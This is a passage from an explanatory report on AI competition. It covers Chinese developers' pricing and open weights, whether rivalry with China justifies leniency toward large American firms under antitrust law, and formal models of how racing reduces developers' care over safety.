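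### Can the companies pay for their own chips?

DeepSeek's accounts suggest that it earns a high margin despite involution, the intense competition that is supposed to destroy profits. From January to July, it kept 82.9% of its revenue from developers and businesses after the direct costs of serving them. The accounts appear to contradict an industry insider who told the state newspaper Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026).

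That margin fits a rule that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors in May, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. The business should earn back the price of its equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, or 60 months, and is the only cost, the margin is

1 − 10/60 ≈ 83%

DeepSeek's prices were low largely because it ran its models efficiently, and it did not sell below its running costs. Other companies may have sold below theirs, since a 99% price cut is hard to explain by efficiency alone.

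Despite its high margin, DeepSeek had total revenue of only 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of the year, while it spent about 11 billion yuan on buying chips and renting servers, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Revenue covered about 4% of that spending. If DeepSeek had charged four times as much for everything and lost no customers, revenue would have covered about 17%. The price war reduced what DeepSeek could spend on chips, but it was not the main reason the company needed investors.

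By September, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had grown to $1 billion, helped by the price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That would cover about a third of its infrastructure spending if spending continued at the same rate.

Chinese developers are no longer all trying to be the cheapest. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, nearly four times DeepSeek's peak price, and competes on what the model can do.

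Chinese AI companies also compete for researchers. Lin reports that companies including ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to hire people away from rivals. Most of the leading companies are within a two-hour flight of one another, so changing jobs is fairly easy. Lin counts hiring from rivals as part of involution because a company that can hire a trained researcher has less reason to train one. But researchers take what they know with them, which helps the companies that are behind. The effect on the country as a whole could be positive as long as companies keep training enough new people.

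### Where DeepSeek came from

In 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI projects. DeepSeek did not yet exist. It began as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used computers to help trade shares. Lin writes that DeepSeek at first avoided outside investors and state money, partly to protect its overseas plans from the Chinese government.

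The rise of unlikely AI developers in China is a good argument against giving a few chosen companies all the chips and money. Officials looking for the country's best developer would have had little reason to pick DeepSeek, which came out of a hedge fund, and a government that reserved scarce chips for its favourites might have left it without any. Xiaomi and Meituan were just as unlikely candidates.

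DeepSeek's success is a weaker argument against state support in general. Alibaba was on the official list, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used open models. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua, a public university. DeepSeek had a rich parent company, which most startups don't, but it could also hire from a large supply of engineers, since China trains up to twice as many PhDs in AI-related fields as the United States. Spending on education helped every developer, including those officials had never heard of.

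The government took an interest in DeepSeek after the company succeeded. In February 2025 Liang had a prominent seat at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders. By June 2026 DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion, with a state-backed AI fund as the main investor. Lin says DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors because they could also provide access to computing power.

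By backing companies after they have proved themselves, the government avoids the hardest part of picking winners. But this works only if it has left room for unknown companies to grow, and that room may shrink as state money and chips go to companies that have already succeeded.

### Why Chinese developers give models away

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets competitors sell access to the model. In June 2026, for example, Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%. Chinese developers have several reasons to publish their weights anyway.

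Open weights help Chinese companies attract foreign users who have never heard of them. Ngai and Leung quote a founder who describes open weights as a hook, because developers build a reputation with free models and later release better closed ones. Lin cites a study in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads, slightly more than American ones.

Downloadable models also help with trust. A bank in Europe might not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers and change what it doesn't like.

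Developers also release models that customers can run themselves because the customers then supply the computing power. This lets a developer reach far more users than its own chips could serve.

Finally, a developer loses fewer sales by publishing a model in China than it would in the United States, because Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for software and often write their own. Ngai and Leung estimate that China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's, which is $237 billion.

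Chinese developers' motives for releasing open weights could fade. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point out that free downloads give a developer less data about how people use its models. A company that has paying customers also has more to lose by giving its best model away. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing new commercial licences. Lin sees open weights as a way to survive in a brutal market rather than a government order. If he is right, the companies may publish less as survival gets easier.

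### Has the rivalry made China stronger?

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that China would remain in the field even if one or two of its AI companies failed, because dozens of them can build competitive models. In the United States, three companies lead. Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter within 12 months. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which was trained entirely on Chinese chips, reached the service's top three in its first month. Usage on OpenRouter partly reflects low prices, so these figures are better evidence of how many useful models China has than of how good its best one is.

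China's many AI developers also have to divide a scarce supply of chips. Guo and Xu estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. As a crude illustration, if three American developers split their country's share equally and ten Chinese developers did the same, each American company would have nearly 17 times as much computing power as each Chinese company. In practice, much of this computing power is used for other work, and companies don't have equal shares. But ten teams with too few chips for large experiments may learn less than three teams with enough.

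Scarcity has also made Chinese developers good at using chips efficiently, as V4.1 Flash shows. Lin worries that price wars reward this kind of engineering and leave companies little time or money for basic research, which may take years to produce results. Involution would fall on the downward side of the inverted-U curve described earlier, where more competition reduces innovation. The evidence that China has reached that point is inconclusive, because its developers have kept within months of the American leaders but mostly by following them.

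Guo and Xu think the deeper problem is weak demand. They describe a Chinese economy with overcapacity, unemployment and falling prices, in which businesses have little reason to automate. They published this in January 2026, and demand for AI itself has grown very quickly since. Z.ai's revenue from selling access to its models rose about sixtyfold in a year, and Alibaba's cloud business said its revenue from tokens had grown more than fifteenfold since the start of 2026. Suppliers have also raised prices by 30%, which is unusual when demand is weak.

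Low wages are a better reason to expect limited gains. An AI tool that saves a tenth of an employee's time is worth about $5,700 a year if the employee earns $57,000, the average Ngai and Leung give for a Chinese AI engineer, and $20,000 if the employee earns $200,000. Chinese developers therefore cannot charge as much for the same tool in China as they could where wages are higher, although they also pay their own engineers less.

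Competition among Chinese AI companies has probably given China more capable developers than a plan to back a few chosen companies would have. But these developers do not earn enough to match American spending on chips, and they would not have closed that gap even if they had stopped undercutting each other on price.

### Beijing's campaign against involution

In 2025 the government began a campaign urging industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality instead of price. Most enforcement has been outside AI. In June 2026 the Beijing market regulator summoned five online shopping platforms over problems such as misleading claims about subsidies, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). In September the national regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections through 2030, according to Global Times' *China's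 top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

The same month, two agencies issued rules for deciding whether a company sells industrial products below cost, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). Officials should use the company's own cost for the product or, if they can't calculate it, the industry average less a margin. The rules don't cover AI models and would be hard to apply to them. DeepSeek charges far more than it costs to run its models but far less than it would need to cover its total spending, so officials would have to decide how much of the training cost to count. Using the industry average could also punish an efficient developer. If the average cost were ten yuan and the developer's own cost were four, a price of five would be profitable but would look like selling below cost.

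Some Chinese officials worry about too little competition in AI rather than too much. In January 2026 Wu Zhenguo, a former antitrust chief, called for guidelines on monopoly risks from control of data, closed systems and algorithms that lock customers in, according to MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026). Preventing monopolies can conflict with curbing excessive competition. Zheng argues that Chinese antitrust enforcers are torn between protecting competition and protecting companies close to the state, and that officials are tempted to tolerate cartels that keep prices up when there is overcapacity. A campaign against low prices could have a similar effect.

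So far, the chip shortage appears to have raised AI prices more than regulators have. It hasn't led to a wave of mergers, and in late November Gul still described dozens of competing developers. Funding is concentrating faster than the industry is consolidating. Z.ai and then MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June, began seeking the same amount again almost immediately, and has hired banks to prepare a Shanghai listing in 2027. If investment falls, the developers with a cloud business, a phone business or state backing will probably outlast the rest.

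## Whether rivalry with China justifies tolerating larger American companies

When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer took a picture of his notes. They included an answer in case somebody asked whether the government should break up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Large American technology companies and their supporters now make the same argument about AI. It depends on four claims:

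- Building frontier AI takes enormous scale.
- Only large companies have that scale.
- Antitrust action would reduce it.
- China would gain as a result.

If any of these is false, competition with China is a weak reason to let large companies merge or to spare them from antitrust cases.

### From Facebook's notes to the AI race

*US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical account by the AI Now Institute, covers much of the argument's early history. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people also worried about the power of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, opposed four antitrust bills on national security grounds. It warned that limits on acquisitions would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, and that a duty to share data could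 put the data in foreign hands. Twelve former defence officials sent a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the bills became law.

Some officials have accepted the argument. In 2019 the Defense Department backed the chip designer Qualcomm's request to suspend an antitrust ruling against it, warning that a weaker Qualcomm would help China's Huawei in mobile networks. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its lawsuit against a $14 billion merger between two makers of network equipment, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper. Axios reported that intelligence officials had wanted the merger approved because blocking it would help Chinese competitors. Roger Alford, an antitrust official whom the department dismissed that summer, attributed the settlement to lobbyists' influence.

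President Joe Biden took the opposite view in a 2021 executive order. He wrote that the right response to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

Both sides used DeepSeek's success in January 2025 to support their arguments. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, saw it as a warning against weakening the largest American companies. An article published by the Brookings Institution treated it as proof that startups, rather than large companies, make the breakthroughs.

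### Does frontier AI need very large companies?

Large American companies laid much of the groundwork for today's AI. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* cites Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, and Amazon, which in 2006 began renting out cloud computing, which AI startups now use. The free-market R Street Institute says the largest technology companies committed $320 billion to AI in 2025. Few other organisations could spend as much from their own income.

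But large companies don't always use what they invent. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more* (2025) reports that Google's engineers built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but managers held it back, possibly to protect the search business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to Elon Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

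OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek began as challengers. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, concludes from such cases that the United States should "choose competition over national champions". Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but its article does not simply repeat what they would like to hear.

ITIF replies that the American challengers relied on large companies. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023, and Google invested in Anthropic. Both startups also needed their partners' data centres. This is a good argument against the view that small companies could have reached the frontier by themselves. DeepSeek doesn't refute this argument, since it was funded by a hedge fund and used an approach that others had already found.

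The reply is less useful as a defence of mergers. By ITIF's own account, Google made its deal with Anthropic within a month of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI because the two companies were competing. A merged Microsoft and Google would have had less reason to fund both startups. A challenger also needs outside money and chips, but the suppliers don't have to own the challenger. In 2025 OpenAI raised another $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

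Relying on large companies also gives them power over their challengers. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) identifies four areas where they can use it: computing, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. For example, if a startup spends half its revenue on rented computing and its cloud supplier raises the price by 20%, the startup loses another tenth of its revenue, while the supplier's own AI team bears no real extra cost.

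Corrigan also fears a "digital monoculture", in which a few rich companies all pursue the same kind of model and share the same blind spots. He suggests that with more variety, a competitor like DeepSeek might have emerged in the United States. This is hard to prove, because a shortage of chips gave Chinese developers, unlike American ones, a reason to use computing power sparingly. The concern extends beyond critics of large companies. A national security commission set up by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that concentration in AI threatened American competitiveness. It found that AI startups had "narrowing paths to growth".

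Developing frontier AI requires scale, and large companies supply much of it. The evidence is stronger for keeping several large companies that can fund independent developers than for letting those companies combine.

### Would antitrust action reduce American scale?

The effect of antitrust action on American AI companies depends on what the government does. Blocking a merger leaves both companies as large as they were. Banning exclusive contracts removes an advantage, but the company keeps its data centres. Even the break-ups the government has sought would mostly have separated Google from its Chrome browser or Meta from Instagram, leaving each company's AI researchers together.

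A forced sale could still reduce the profits that pay for AI. CCIA's *To Lead the World in AI Development* argues that long lawsuits divert money from research and that companies will invest less if success brings government intervention. ITIF adds that investors fund AI startups partly because a larger company might buy them. Brookings wants the government to make stock market listings easier instead, so that investors have another way to get their money back.

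The likely loss of scale from antitrust cases looks small compared with the American lead in computing. Guo and Xu estimate that the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If antitrust cases reduced the American total by a tenth, which would be a very large effect for a few lawsuits, the United States would still have about 4.5 times as much. But even a small cut could matter more if it fell entirely on one leading developer.

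By September 2026, the government had failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Two of the cases concerned Google's search and advertising businesses, and the third concerned Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come. Court decisions so far therefore give little support to the fear that American enforcers will dismantle the country's AI leaders, although the threat alone might discourage some investment.

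### What the Google ruling said about AI

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying Apple, Samsung and other companies to make it the default search engine. He decided on remedies in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). By then, AI had changed the case. No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedy hearing did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

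Mehta found the AI market "highly competitive". New companies kept entering, funding was plentiful, and developers repeatedly overtook one another. Google's models had no clear technical advantage. Much of the supporting testimony came from Google's employees and its expert witness, who had an interest in describing fierce competition, but an OpenAI executive agreed with them.

The judge let Google keep Chrome and Android. He also let it keep paying for default placement, because a ban could have badly hurt the companies that receive the money. But he prohibited exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The restrictions last six years.

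CCIA cites the ruling as recognition that competition works better than regulation, but omits that Mehta also rejected Google's own proposals as too weak. They would have let Google keep the advantages in data and quality that its illegal contracts had helped it build. He also wrote that Google must not use its dominance in search to gain the same position in AI. He let Google keep Chrome because Google had not used it to impose the illegal restrictions, a reason unrelated to China.

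In his ruling, Mehta widened the definition of a "Qualified Competitor", a company entitled to Google's data, so that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify. The definition excludes companies that pose a risk to national security. A court can therefore give American rivals access to a dominant company's data without also giving it to DeepSeek, which answers at least part of CCIA's 2021 warning.

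Critics think the judge was too optimistic about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that no AI rival has a customer base like Google's and that Google is adding AI to every product it sells. The criticism is reasonable, since one company can reach users much more easily than its rivals even when their models are equally good.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states that sued want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that, without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The appeals could make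 the remedy stricter or eliminate it. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### Has antitrust action helped foreign rivals before?

Supporters of antitrust restraint often cite Xerox. The FTC brought a case against the company in the 1970s, and a 1975 settlement required it to license its copier patents to competitors. R Street argues that the long case paralysed Xerox and handed its market to Japanese companies, although American customers got lower prices. The timing fits, and the settlement may have accelerated Xerox's decline, but Japanese competition was coming anyway. By 1970, Canon was already selling a copier that used its own process and avoided Xerox's patents. Xerox was also slow to offer small, cheap copiers.

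The television and radio maker RCA is a more troubling example. A 1958 settlement required RCA to license its colour television patents to American companies without charge. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that RCA then looked abroad for licensing income and sold its technology to Japanese manufacturers, which later beat the American ones. If he was right, the settlement helped foreign competitors by giving RCA a reason to license its technology abroad. A similar order in AI could have the same effect unless it also limited foreign sales, as export controls do for chips.

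Supporters of antitrust enforcement prefer the example of AT&T, which had a telephone monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, developed the transistor, and monopoly profits gave its scientists the freedom to do basic research. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its more than 7,800 existing patents for free. Corrigan cites a study by the economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues, which found that inventions building on those patents rose by about 15% in fields outside telecommunications. Small and medium-sized companies made many of these inventions. Corrigan also notes that AT&T had invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its main business.

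The AT&T case offers some support to both sides, because a monopoly paid for the inventions and antitrust action then spread them. The settlement left AT&T in one piece, so the study is evidence for opening up a dominant company's technology but provides little evidence about the effects of a break-up. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation within telecommunications, where sharing patents did not help because AT&T could still keep competitors out.

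Japan provides evidence about whether countries need a national champion, a large domestic company that the government favours or shields so that it can compete abroad. In 2001 Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter compared Japanese industries, treating larger shifts in companies' market shares over time as a sign of more rivalry. Industries with more rivalry at home had larger shares of world exports, especially where companies spent heavily on research. Industries that the government protected from imports did worse.

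The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because a burst of invention could both make market shares less stable and raise exports. It also covers industries in which building a new product cost far less than training a frontier model. Still, it suggests another reading of the Xerox and RCA cases, because the Japanese companies that took American markets had grown up facing domestic rivals, not as sheltered monopolies. Canon competed with Ricoh, Minolta and Sharp at home, much as DeepSeek now competes with Alibaba and Moonshot.

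ITIF says that China encourages or requires mergers to create companies that can conquer world markets. That may be true of some industries, but not of Chinese AI, in which dozens of developers compete. ITIF argues more convincingly that Beijing punished Alibaba for Jack Ma's defiance rather than for the company's size. Even so, China's leniency towards large companies would be a reason for American leniency only if it had made Chinese AI stronger, and competition among its developers seems to have helped it more.

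### Should Chinese companies count as competitors?

American AI may look concentrated only because regulators leave out foreign companies. *The Missing Rival*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes this objection to several investigations in Europe, Brazil and Italy, and to a joint statement by American, British and European authorities. It notes that the investigations and the statement focus on companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and barely mention China when they define the market.

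The effect is easy to calculate. Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If four American companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a wider market also includes two Chinese companies with 15% and 10%, the American shares shrink in proportion, to 30%, 22.5%, 15% and 7.5%, and the index falls to about 2,013.

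If the two smallest American companies then wanted to merge, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares:

| | American companies only | With two Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| HHI before the merger | 3,000 | 2,013 |
| Increase from the merger | 400 | 225 |
| HHI after the merger | 3,400 | 2,238 |

The FTC and the Justice Department issued merger guidelines in 2023 that the Trump administration kept in 2025. Under them, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, though the merging companies can try to prove otherwise. The presumption applies here whether or not the market includes the Chinese companies.

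The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Under those rules, including the Chinese companies would have removed the presumption against the merger, so the result can depend as much on the threshold as on which competitors are counted.

A more fragmented Chinese industry would lower the index further. But even ten Chinese companies of equal size would need a combined market share of about 29% to bring the index after the merger down to 1,800.

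Real shares can be much more lopsided than these. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion questions a day, Meta's assistant over 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and the search startup Perplexity 30 million. The index for these six is about 5,250, and leaving out DeepSeek raises it only to about 5,570. Chatbot use has changed a lot since then, but counting a small foreign rival does little to lower the index when one company has most of the users.

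### When Chinese models are real substitutes

The usual way to decide who belongs in a market is to imagine that one company owned all the American models and raised their prices slightly, often by 5%. If so many customers would switch to Chinese models that the increase lost money, the Chinese models belong in the same market. The largest loss of sales that the company could bear is

price increase / (price increase + profit margin)

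With a margin of 60% of the original price, a 5% price increase becomes unprofitable if sales fall by more than 5/65, or about 7.7%. If more than that share of sales would go to Chinese models, they are close enough substitutes to count as part of the same market.

The answer varies by customer. Many businesses already use Chinese models for high-volume tasks such as sorting support requests. According to the congressional commission cited in The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, these models dominate worldwide usage rankings on OpenRouter and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But popularity on services that attract price-conscious developers doesn't show how other customers would respond. Many businesses already pay several times more for closed models than for open ones with similar scores, so paying another 5% might not make them switch.

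Customers who need the best available model have fewer alternatives, because Chinese models usually trail by months. But the gap can close quickly for a particular skill. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could write complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release, some customers could download a comparable Chinese model before they could buy the American one.

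Market shares based on revenue can also understate how widely customers use free models. If a company downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on rented American servers, Alibaba earns nothing and so gains no market share, even though Qwen may have replaced an American product.

### What the House chairmen found

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They began the investigation after Airbnb said publicly that it preferred Qwen to American models because Qwen was "fast and cheap", as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a letter to the company.

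IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what three companies told the investigators:

- Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one model could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.
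- Anysphere makes Cursor, whose Composer 2 model builds on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the original model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. Running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the chairmen acknowledged.

The chairmen nevertheless compared the models with equipment from Huawei, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese network equipment. AI models can be harder to trace than equipment because companies can modify and rename them. But DoorDash's answers suggest that dependence on the models is still limited in most uses. Chinese developers also can't withdraw downloaded copies, so they have less power over existing customers than the comparison implies.

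The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the low prices partly to state investment funds and subsidised computing, which help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Subsidies can't fully explain the prices, since DeepSeek charged well above the cost of running its models.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can tell where its parts came from. These proposals are not yet law.

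The proposed bans would weaken the case for counting Chinese companies as competitors. A federal contractor barred from using Qwen gains nothing from Alibaba's competition. For that customer, the index in the earlier example returns from 2,013 to 3,000, and a merger between the two smallest American companies again adds 400 points rather than 225. The government can have good security reasons for a ban, but it can't then approve a merger on the grounds that Chinese competition will protect the same customers.

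The chairmen mainly propose building an American open-weight model that can match Chinese models, which would add a competitor rather than protect existing ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote American open models was also advancing in Congress in September.

American developers with closed models have little incentive to release an open one, because they could lose paying customers to it. Meta had more reason to publish its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. A new company with no closed model would also have more to gain from releasing an open one, but it would still need funding for its chips.

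## How a race can reduce care over safety

Mergers, break-ups and bans on foreign models change how many developers race against one another, which can affect how careful each one is. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could use to build a better model. The developer that finishes first gets most of the reward, but if its model causes a disaster, its rivals and the public suffer too. Each developer therefore bears the whole burden of being careful but receives only part of the benefit.

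Suppose two more weeks of testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and the developer would bear a fifth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. Testing is worth $20 million to the developer. It will test if the delay costs $5 million in sales, but not if a rival is about to release a similar model and the delay would cost $30 million. The public would still be much better off with the test in that case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

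### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

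A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team dislikes a rival's success. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Take the case in which every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win and expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is enough to win, and expect about *s* − Δ. It gains nothing by cutting corners as long as

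s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e* if its lead, Δ, is smaller than the enmity, *e*, and full safety otherwise.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The second team would prefer this because its expected payoff would be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. Either halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.8.

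Both teams would prefer a safer race. At a safety level of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would get 1 and the second team 0.5. But the second team could then win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. A promise to be careful is therefore believable only if somebody can enforce it.

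The formula partly supports the case for the United States racing ahead for the sake of safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it to make AI safe. But how a country gains its lead also matters. If doubling its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

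### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. At μ = 5, capability matters much more, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

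| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know one another's capabilities, the best of *n* teams has an average lead of μ/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves the lead. Adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety. Since the most capable team wins, the race is dangerous only when every team is weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

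The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. Learning rivals' capabilities can lower or raise the risk. At μ = 1, it lowers the risk with two teams from 56% to 42%, because a team that turns out to be well ahead can be careful and still win. At μ = 5, it raises the risk from 3% to 10%, because two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful may discover that they are nearly level. At maximum enmity, knowing rivals' capabilities never makes the race safer.

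In this model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If *d* is the difference between two countries' scores, the country with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a difference of 0.1, the better country wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1 and 73% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

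More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. In a simulation with high enmity, countries that knew each other's capabilities took fewer risks than countries that knew only their own when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6. Above that, openness made the race more dangerous.

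Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving its claims, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own quickly. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Reliable information might have prevented that race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 instead spurred a race by showing the United States that it was behind but close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory, but one case for each situation isn't enough to test it.

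The best measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models are public, so both countries know they are fairly close. This probably helps safety as long as a small lead doesn't decide who wins. A lead is less decisive in the commercial race because some customers switch models every few months. But if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months settled the outcome, the same measurements could encourage both countries to take less care over safety.

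### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Safety research can backfire if it leads countries to deploy something they would otherwise not have deployed. Suppose two rival countries refuse to use a weapon that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 10% and both countries deploy the weapon, the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

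*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when a technology becomes safer. Two countries gradually learn about a new technology. In each period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or deploy a weaker version they understand better. In one example with low enmity, both countries always deploy the most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the country that is behind may wait, and above 20% the leader may too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

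Larger safety improvements reduce the danger, and so do small ones when countries would have deployed the technology anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high. The result is therefore a weak argument against safety research when rivals are bitter enemies. It better supports making sure that no one mistakes a partial improvement for a complete one.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead never reduces safety. But if luck can help a country win from behind, a trailing country may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, while catching up would let it achieve the same performance more safely. It takes this gamble when enmity is high and it is capable enough to have a real chance. If enmity is only moderate or the country is too far behind, it doesn't gamble, and catching up makes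 the race more dangerous.

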